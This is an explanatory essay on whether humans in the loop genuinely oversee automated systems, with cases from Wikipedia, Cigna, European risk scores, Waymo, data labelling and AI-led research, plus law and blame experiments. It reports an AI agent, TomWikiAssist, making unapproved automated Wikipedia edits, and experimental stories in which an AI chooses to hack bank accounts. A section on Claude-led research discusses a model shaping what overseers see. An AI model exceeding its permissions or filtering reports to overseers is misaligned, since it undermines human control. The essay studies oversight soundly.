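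The English-language editors then voted 40 to 2 in March to prohibit using language models to generate or rewrite articles, according to ARY News' *Wikipedia bans editors from using AI to generate article content* (2026). An earlier guideline had only discouraged using them to create new articles from scratch. Editors may still use a model for two tasks whose results they can judge themselves. They may ask it for basic corrections to their own writing, if they review the corrections and the model adds no new content. They may also use it for translation if they know the original language well enough to check the result, as Ta Nea's *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent* (2026) explains.

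Supporters of the ban give two reasons that could eventually conflict. In *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026), Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales speaks mainly about accuracy, saying that fabricated output has become less common in newer models but remains "very, very bad". If accuracy were the only reason, a sufficiently reliable model would remove the case for the ban. IBTimes Singapore's *No AI Writing Allowed* interprets the rule as protecting a process in which a human editor has to take responsibility for the text, even if a machine could have written it correctly. That reason would still apply if models improved, but it would also mean rejecting accurate articles that readers might want.

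One of the first cases after the vote was easy to decide. An AI agent called TomWikiAssist had been editing since late February, on subjects that included AI oversight. When volunteers asked about the activity, the replies openly attributed it to an AI agent. Editors blocked it indefinitely for using AI text and making automated edits without approval. Complaints of an interrogation then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's creator, a technology executive, could have asked for the approval that other automated accounts need.

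Most AI text arrives without such a disclosure. IBTimes Singapore notes that detection tools are unreliable and sometimes flag people who write in a plain style. Under the rule, editors should therefore consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's other policies and what else the person has written, and not punish anyone for style alone. This protects human writers but creates more work for the volunteers who check the text.

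The volume of work is probably the greatest threat to the arrangement. According to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), tools flagged about 20 per cent of new articles and drafts as AI-written in late 2025 and 15 to 16 per cent in early 2026. People may be submitting less AI text, or it may have become harder to recognise. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete suspected AI articles without the usual discussion. This saves time but removes some of the deliberation that the ban is supposed to protect.

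Participation is also uneven. Forty-two votes settled a rule for Wikipedia, which has many thousands of active editors, though anyone could have joined the discussion. New editors usually start as readers, and the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. It attributed the fall partly to AI systems that answer questions directly. If fewer readers become editors, Wikipedia could have too few volunteers to apply its rules, even if volunteers keep full authority over them.

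### Who writes the summary?

The best-known example of Audrey Tang's "loop of humanity" is Taiwan's consultations with Polis, a free program for large discussions. Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software groups people with similar votes and highlights the statements that several groups support, much as Community Notes looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree.

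In 2015, a volunteer-run process called vTaiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants split into a group that favoured Uber and one that favoured the taxi trade, but both supported conditions such as proper insurance. Facilitators took the points of agreement to a public meeting with officials, Uber and taxi representatives, and the government drew on them for new rules the next year. Participants wrote the statements and voted on them, and could shift the discussion by raising something nobody else had thought of. But the government could choose which consultations to act on. By 2018, vTaiwan's organisers counted 26 issues and said that about 80 per cent had led to government action, by their own definition of action. Officials used the process less in later years.

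The *Habermas Machine*, an experimental Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, gives the software a larger role. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many possible joint statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the leading statements. Members then criticise the winner, the language model revises it, and they vote on the results.

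The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, a modest margin, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided at the end, but this result is harder to interpret because members never spoke to each other directly. They may have been persuaded by each other's reasons, or they may have moved towards a well-written statement presented as representing everyone.

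Critics of such systems object that whoever summarises an opinion shapes it. The Habermas Machine partly addresses this by letting each member check whether the statement reflects their own view and protest if it doesn't. The researchers also found that successful statements included dissenting views instead of just repeating the majority's. But the model chooses which statement the group sees, and members can't easily detect a choice between several that they would all accept. Suppose five residents discuss a new taxi app, and all of them would endorse both "allow the app once its drivers have insurance" and "keep the app out until its drivers have insurance". The condition is the same, but a busy council might read the first as support and the second as opposition.

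A human mediator has the same power and may use it less fairly. But a biased mediator affects only the groups they work with, while a bias in one model would affect every group that uses it, usually in the same direction. Organisers could reduce the risk by publishing the original opinions next to the summary and letting members write a rival statement for the final vote. This objection applies less to Polis because it leaves the statements in participants' own words. Its organisers still choose the question, write some of the opening statements and decide which submissions to remove, so a participant who thinks the question is the wrong one may have no way to put that to a vote.

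## Which institutions use people as helpers to an automated process?

Institutions usually use people as helpers either because a law or contract requires a person's approval or because the software can't yet finish the job without a human answer. In both cases, someone else has fixed the purpose, the method and the default result before the helper starts work. The best-documented case of required approval comes from an American health insurer that refuses small claims in bulk.

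### Fifty denials at a time

Cigna, one of the largest insurers in the United States, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check bills after a patient has had a test or treatment. The company keeps a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which it will pay for each one. Software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on the bill against this list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, and is denied when the doctor signs. Many states require insurers to have a doctor review a claim before they deny it on medical grounds.

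In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors were signing these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to "click and submit" 50 claims.

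PxDx also made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small bills. A conventional denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former executive who led PxDx's development, told the reporters that it was cheaper to pay small bills without looking at them. With PxDx, a denial took only a click. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that by doing so Cigna would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, save about $2.4 million and create "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The people who chose to add it had far more influence over the refusals than the doctors who later signed them.

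Cigna disputes much of this account. In a public reply, it says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks this way, and that the refusals make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. It says patients have already been treated by then, and those who used a doctor in its network shouldn't receive a bill. The doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also says that the savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

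These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If Cigna refused 6 per cent of the claims it checked in early 2022, then 300,000 refusals would mean it had checked about five million. But software approved the 94 per cent, so that figure is not evidence of how carefully doctors considered the other 6 per cent.

The two accounts differ most over how the doctors handled the rest. In Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna says each mismatched claim goes to a physician for individual review, with no more than 50 sent at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides of a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They write that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

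Cigna's best defence is that its doctors may have little else to read. If its policy covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses and the bill lists none of them, reading the bill for longer won't change that. But a doctor who only confirms that two codes differ is repeating the software's comparison, so the signature satisfies a rule that requires a doctor without adding any medical judgement.

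A doctor's judgement could have mattered in the case of Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay because the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which nobody could show before having a first test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter cited van Terheyden's medical records, which the PxDx process did not use, but to correct the mistake the doctor also had to be willing to question the standard.

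Cigna (2025) has also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company can fairly say that PxDx isn't artificial intelligence, but matching codes by a fixed rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The label matters little for the doctor's role, because a simple rule can leave a reviewer with as little to decide as a complicated model can.

The lawsuit has not yet settled how the doctors worked, though it may. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system to issue the denials. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plans' wording plainly rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm and having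 a doctor merely push the button.

At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors only pushed a button. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it had refused their claims in some other way.

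According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026 and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The stipulation also mentions a similar case in Connecticut. The court had set a trial for November 2027. In *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, Hoff (2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of three million members. Some states have made their rules more specific. An Arizona law that took effect in the summer of 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

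### Scores that officials may change

Public officials often have a clearer right to disagree with software than Cigna's doctors did, but they seldom exercise it. From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A clerk asked each person a set of questions and entered the answers, and software computed a profile, which the clerk could then change. People in the third profile, whom the software classed as furthest from finding work, could get very little of the usual training or job placement.

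Clerks changed 0.58 per cent of the profiles. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz studied the system in 2015 for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Explanations for this include clerks' lack of time, fear of what a supervisor would say and belief that the software was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government needed a firmer legal basis for the profiling, and the government ended it in 2019.

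Prison staff in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009. They regularly enter information about each prisoner, and the software rates the risk of outcomes such as violent reoffending as low, medium or high. Staff can change the rating before others use it in decisions about leave and parole. According to the most widely quoted figure, staff change 3.2 per cent of ratings.

Spanish police use software called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a level of risk that determines how much protection the woman gets. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that officers accept the software's level about 95 per cent of the time.

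The natural reply is that officials change few scores because they agree with the rest. An override rate alone can't refute this, but it does limit how many errors the officials can have caught. Let *o* be the share of scores they change, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* their catch rate. They can't correct a score without changing it, so *e* × *c* can't be greater than *o*, and therefore

*c* ≤ *o* / *e*

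If officials caught at least half of the errors, the software can't have been wrong more than twice as often as they changed it.

| System | Share of scores changed | Highest error rate at which officials could have caught half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | 0.58% | 1.2% |
| RisCanvi | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| VioGén | about 5% | about 10% |

The reply is weak for Poland. For it to hold, a short interview would have to sort nearly 99 per cent of people into the right one of three groups, and even two careful clerks who interviewed the same people separately would probably agree less often than that. The reply is more plausible for Spain. Spanish officers can only raise a level, so their 5 per cent should be compared only with the cases where the software set the level too low, which may be fewer than one in ten.

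The limit applies only to recorded changes. A Polish clerk who knew how the answers affected the profile could have recorded a hesitant reply in the way that led to better help. The software would then have produced the profile she wanted, and the records would have shown that she agreed with it. Officials who enter the data may therefore have more influence than their override rate suggests, but nobody can review it.

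A low score has the most serious consequences in Spain. The New York Times described an official review of the killings of 98 women whose cases were in VioGén. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These figures don't show how often the software is wrong. Most women who report abuse receive one of those two ratings, so many killings could come from this group even if each woman in it faced a fairly low risk. Still, if an officer accepts a low rating without looking further, the woman loses protection she might have had.

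Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, in January 2025 and dropped the lowest level. This protects women at the bottom of the scale without relying on officers to override the system more often. The ministry has more control over outcomes than officers do, because it changed the result for a whole group of women at once, while an officer can change it for only one woman at a time.

### Remote help for driverless cars

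Robotaxi companies need people because their cars still encounter situations the software can't resolve. At Waymo, the largest American operator, when the software can't determine something with confidence, such as whether a road is closed, the car can send a request to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the company's remote assistants give its cars guidance but do not drive them. The software keeps control of steering, braking and speed, and Waymo has said elsewhere that the software may reject a suggested path. Some of the assistants work in the Philippines. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey that month, the company said it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

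The assistants have more influence than the word "guidance" can suggest. Suppose a car stops behind a school bus and its software prompts an assistant to say whether the bus is letting children off. If the assistant wrongly answers no and the car drives on, the software controlled every movement, but its decision depended on the assistant's answer. The assistant influences that one manoeuvre, but the software determines when to send a question and which question to send. If it fails to detect that it has misread a scene, it sends no request.

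In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and the company reported that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But some cars asked for confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars stood waiting in junctions and added to the congestion.

While a car waits like this, the assistant is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the car doesn't proceed without an answer. That gave the assistants no more say over the process. When waiting for answers held up the cars, Waymo gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and with less need to ask. This was probably sensible, since an assistant may know little about an empty junction that the car doesn't, but it also shows how temporary the assistant's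 role can be.

### Judgements that a system learns from

Unlike a remote assistant's answer, which affects one car, a data labeller's answer can affect every later decision by the system it trains. To train a filter for ChatGPT, OpenAI paid a company called Sama from late 2021 to have workers in Kenya label examples of violent, hateful and sexual text. In a 2023 Time magazine investigation by Billy Perrigo, workers said they read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. That would leave two to four minutes for each passage, and some were over 1,000 words long. Sama said workers were expected to label 70 passages a shift, which would leave nearly eight minutes for each, and could earn up to $3.74 an hour.

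These workers supplied the judgement the software lacked about what a passage meant. Without such labels, OpenAI would have had nothing to train that filter on, so removing the labellers as a group would have made more difference than removing Cigna's doctors. But the labellers had no say over the categories or what the filter would block. Suppose one category is "sexual violence" and a labeller reads a survivor's account of an assault. She may think that people should be free to discuss such accounts, but if the form asks only whether the passage describes sexual violence, she has to answer yes. The data would not record her doubt, and a filter trained on her answer could block other survivors' accounts.

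The usual way of checking the work makes this worse. A company may ask several people to label the same passage, keep the majority's answer and treat the other answers as mistakes. That removes careless errors, but also the answer of the one person who noticed something the rest missed.

Content moderators, who decide whether a post stays up, work under a similar check. In 2019, Casey Newton reported in The Verge that auditors at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix re-examined a sample of each moderator's decisions, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy. A moderator who correctly removed a post but gave the wrong reason could lose marks. Accuracy here means agreement with the auditor's reading of the policy. A moderator who thinks the policy itself is wrong can tell a supervisor, but acting on that view would lower her score.

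By default, the system runs without the labeller once she has finished. The company applies the model to millions of passages she will never see, and may ask for more labels only in cases that are difficult for the model. Companies now also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write example answers and marking criteria. These experts have more influence over what counts as a good answer, which brings them closer to being participants, but the company still decides which criteria to use and what to do with the model.

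### Research that Claude "leads"

AI laboratories are a harder case because their researchers create the systems that are taking over part of their work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. By Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of that work under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern and wrote that "people still set our research priorities".

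Both statements come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its index. Each company also has reasons to present itself as moving fast and in control. The 26 per cent is a share of the work, not of the important decisions. It could consist largely of routine experiments or include choices that determine what the next model can do.

If the statements are accurate, such a laboratory still passes the *purpose* test, since people choose what to investigate. It also passes the *rules* test, since staff can change Claude's instructions or stop using it for a given kind of work. That gives them much more control than the Polish clerks, who could change only one profile at a time.

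The *standard* test is less certain. Researchers may define what counts as a successful experiment and still depend on a model to report whether it succeeded. If the model also selects which results to mention, it affects what the researchers will want to investigate next. They would still set the priorities, but from evidence the model had selected, much as a caseworker reads a file after seeing its score.

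The published figures don't settle the *default* test. "Supervision" could mean that a person has to approve each stage of a project, or that the project continues unless somebody objects. Even required approval may be a weak check, since Anthropic's testers stopped few dangerous commands at a permission prompt. On the *removing the person* test, the research programme would lose its direction without people, but some of the projects that Claude leads might run to completion. The people who direct a laboratory can therefore be participants while some of its staff become helpers on particular projects.

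### How a participant becomes a helper

An institution can turn participants into helpers simply by giving them more cases, less time for each or a reason to avoid disagreeing with the machine, even if it never tells them to agree. These pressures reinforce each other. Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office works eight hours a day and needs one minute to read and confirm a recommendation but 20 minutes to override one, because she has to write a justification.

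| Claims per day | Time to override one | Most she can override in a day | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 minutes | 14 | 7% |
| 400 | 20 minutes | 4 | 1% |
| 400 | 2 minutes | 80 | 20% |

When the office doubles the number of claims she handles, the most she can override falls from 7 per cent of them to 1 per cent. If the software is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, she can correct no more than a fifth of its errors, however good her judgement is. Her legal powers and job description haven't changed. The office could restore most of her ability to override claims without reducing her workload if it let her give a reason in two minutes instead of 20.

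The volume of claims explains much of the Cigna case. If doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna could refuse so many small claims cheaply only if the doctors did very little with each one. An institution that expects people to exercise judgement has to pay for their time or handle fewer cases.

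*Time per case* matters even when nobody sets a limit, because managers tend to reward what they measure. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that they received an equally prominent count of their wrong refusals. Even a conscientious doctor who sees only her case count knows that working faster raises it, but can't see how that harms patients.

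People who disagree can also put their own jobs at risk. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who worked for Cigna as a medical director for nearly 15 years. She often found mistakes in files that the company's nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected the file and so prevented an almost certain denial. She says her managers put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 that she could lose her job if she didn't work faster.

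Day's account shows how careful review can look like poor performance. The time she spent on the baby's file counted against her, and the denial she prevented would not have appeared on a measure of speed. Her account concerns files that nurses had prepared, so it isn't direct evidence of how doctors handled PxDx batches.

Some institutions penalise staff for disagreeing with the machine. UnitedHealth, another American insurer, owned naviHealth, whose software predicted how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. The HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

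If the target applied to each patient, anyone's judgement could change a predicted stay of 20 days by less than five hours. If it applied to the average, an employee responsible for 100 such patients could add 20 days in total, enough to give four of them five more days each. A fifth patient who was recovering slowly could stay longer only if another patient went home earlier than predicted.

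## What do the law and the affected person gain from a human in the loop?

Lawmakers in Europe, Britain and California have tried to stop institutions from leaving important decisions to software alone. Their rules depend on different facts about the human reviewer, and several apply only if nobody really took part in the decision. Those rules don't cover an institution that employs a genuine reviewer, so the people it decides about can lose rights because a human was in the loop.

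| Law | The test | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law | Whether a decision was "based solely on automated processing" | May 2018 |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision | February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Whether a person knew how to interpret the output, reviewed it with other relevant information and had authority to change the decision | In force since January 2026; businesses using the technology must comply by January 2027 |
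| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Whether people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

### A score that counts as a decision

Article 22 covers decisions that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree. An institution may leave such a decision to software only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person is entitled to safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the result.

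An institution might try to avoid these duties by having one company calculate a score and another company's employee act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) largely prevents this. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about its data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

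The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the loan applicant, OQ, couldn't get a useful explanation from anyone. The scoring agency, SCHUFA, would owe her none because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

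This test depends on how closely the result follows the score, so SCHUFA couldn't avoid it by pointing to a bank employee who signs the refusal. The test would treat a loan officer who copied the score the same as one who studied every file and always agreed with it. That suits the applicant, who needs to know how SCHUFA reached the score in either case. But the court gave no figure for "strongly", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a score if lenders refuse only seven in ten of the applicants who score badly.

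### What Uber's reviewers had to show

Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered reviewers within a single company, Uber. A law firm's summary, BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, describes four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. Software used dozens of rules to search for signs of fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings, so on paper they had both the duty and the power to disagree with it.

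The court nevertheless held that Uber had decided three of the cases solely by automated means. Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. According to Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, the court found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act". A lower court had accepted them as genuine.

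The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really taken part. The interview doesn't prove that the interviewer listened, since Uber could have decided beforehand, but it did give the reviewers a source of evidence other than the software. The driver's chance to speak was the best sign the court found of the reviewers' agency.

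That interview may be why the driver was refused an explanation of the algorithm. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Dutch rulings, that the court limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. The three drivers whose reviews were symbolic were entitled to learn which factors the software used and roughly how it weighted them. The interviewed driver's request for this information failed, although Uber had told that driver, unlike the others, which behaviour led to the closure.

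Metikoš considers this limit a mistake, because software can play a crucial part in a decision even when a person makes the final call. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a similar request about a decision that wasn't fully automated. The Dutch court did reject Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything, but getting the information proved difficult. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, records a further ruling against Uber in October 2023, which brought penalties of €584,000.

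The AI Act, which the EU adopted the following year, closes part of this gap. Its Article 86 covers many kinds of high-risk AI. Someone harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask the institution to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final choice.

### Britain and California define involvement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since rewritten it. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A court would therefore have reason to examine what a reviewer did, as the Amsterdam court did in the Uber case.

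The same Act made it easier to make decisions without a human reviewer. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, though tighter limits remain on those that use sensitive data such as health records or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. For many decisions, this moves human review from before the result to after it, when it may help only those who ask for it.

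California's definition of human involvement is the most detailed of the four. To meet it, a loan officer who sees a score of 40 and a recommendation to refuse must know what the 40 means, analyse it together with any other relevant information and have authority to grant the loan. Sterz and colleagues similarly require an overseer to have knowledge and causal power. California's definition doesn't set a minimum time for each file, but an officer who approved each recommendation in a second or two could hardly claim to have analysed it.

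If the loan officer meets all three conditions, the rules don't cover the lender's software, so the lender doesn't owe applicants notice, a chance to opt out or information about the software's logic. Applicants may well be better off with a careful loan officer than with these rights, but they can do little to check that she is careful. Even a lender that does rely on the software may refuse opt-outs if it lets applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

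In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The bill would also have required employers that relied "primarily" on software to have a human reviewer gather and consider other relevant information. That wording would have covered many cases like Uber's without requiring a court to decide whether the review was symbolic. California enacted a law on dismissals in September 2026.

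### Is a prepared overseer better than a required one?

Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a duty, so an institution can't use it to escape the law. Companies that supply high-risk AI must design it so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires institutions that use the AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

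Baum and Laux prefer a well-prepared switch to a perfunctory gate, and they apply this preference to these two laws. An institution can satisfy the wording of Article 22 with a gate. Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene, and whose position allows them to reduce its risks substantially. In a benefits office, this person might watch the pattern of stopped payments and suspend the software if it began to flag everyone who had recently left a shelter.

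The two laws differ more in wording than in practice. European regulators' guidelines already say that a reviewer under Article 22 must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and Uber lost because it couldn't show that its reviewers' role was more than symbolic. Article 14 also requires human confirmation in some cases. If AI identifies someone from a distance by their face or another physical feature, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The legislators evidently thought that the power to step in wasn't enough protection against a false match.

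Article 14 may also prevent more bad decisions than Article 22, but Article 22 is more useful to somebody who has already received one. OQ and the Uber drivers used the GDPR to challenge what had happened to them. Article 14 puts duties on companies, and regulators enforce them. A claimant can complain to a regulator, but Article 14 doesn't entitle her to a new decision.

### Can an oversight rule excuse a bad tool?

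Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when institutions obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. He also found that the false assurance of oversight makes faulty or controversial software seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

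A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling, *State v. Loomis*, illustrates the second fault. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had consulted a risk score whose maker kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to use such scores, with written warnings about their limits, partly because a score could not determine the sentence and judges could disagree with it. That freedom to disagree helped justify a tool whose method neither the judge nor the defendant could examine.

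Green would require an agency to show, before adopting software, that the software suits the decision and that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Under this rule, the Allegheny call screeners' record of departing from wrong scores would be evidence in favour of their system, while a promise to train staff would be little evidence that oversight works.

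Defenders of oversight duties can reply that Green's criticism is strongest against rules that an institution can satisfy simply by assigning someone to oversee a system. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, so a system that nobody can oversee does not comply. If properly enforced, the duty would keep that system out of use instead of excusing it. A court applied similar pressure in the Uber case when it treated Uber's failure to explain what its reviewers did as a reason to rule against the company.

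Much then depends on what regulators accept as proof. Baum and Laux concede that it is hard to say how much an overseer must reduce risk without an agreed standard of "safe enough". A regulator that accepted training certificates would confirm Green's fears, but one that asked what share of planted errors staff caught and how many correct results they reversed would be seeking much the same evidence as he does. Laux's earlier paper, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), adds that lawmakers should expect some overseers to be incompetent or have bad incentives, and should build institutions to check them.

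### Where the blame falls

Oversight can also harm the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a technological system fails, the nearest human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control over the failure. She coined the phrase *moral crumple zone* for this person, who shields the system from blame much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

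One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of a plane they had been trained to fly mostly through automation. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that blaming "pilot error" draws attention away from the airlines and designers who had left them with so little practice.

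The benefits caseworker who handles 400 claims a day could end up in a similar position. She has time to override only about four of them, yet her name is on every decision. An investigator who opens a wrongly stopped claim will find that she approved it.

Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested whether people shift blame towards the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which about 1,800 people read a story about a bank's lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants then rated the person's responsibility from 0 to 100.

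Participants assigned the person between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the other team member was an AI. They did this even when they had to imagine being that person, although people usually avoid blaming themselves. In one experiment, participants' belief that the AI had less autonomy statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the difference. This supports Elish's account, because participants added to the person's responsibility without any evidence that the person had done something wrong. The support is modest because they still assigned much of the responsibility to the AI. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the experiments, and real investigators usually have more information than a short story provides.

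However, people don't always blame the human. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used stories in which someone stole money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
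| The human tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to make money by hacking | about 87 | about 57 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and the human decides to hack | about 94 | about 25 |

Participants blamed the AI more when it chose the illegal method itself. But they judged a human more harshly for the same choice, giving 94 points to a human who decided to hack and 74 to an AI that did.

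The stories also show that a fuller account of what happened can easily change the human's share. In one version, the developer had skipped the AI's safety tests. Participants gave the user lower ratings, even though in this version the user had also left the AI unsupervised. When another version described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28.

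These users gave the AI instructions rather than reviewing its recommendations, so the figures can't be applied directly to a caseworker. Still, the two sets of experiments are fairly consistent. Participants blamed the human more when they didn't know who had done what, and less when they learned that the AI had chosen the method or that a developer had been careless. An incomplete record may therefore expose a caseworker to more blame than the software itself does. If the record showed the recommendation, how much time she had for the claim and which manager set the threshold, an investigator would have other people to question.

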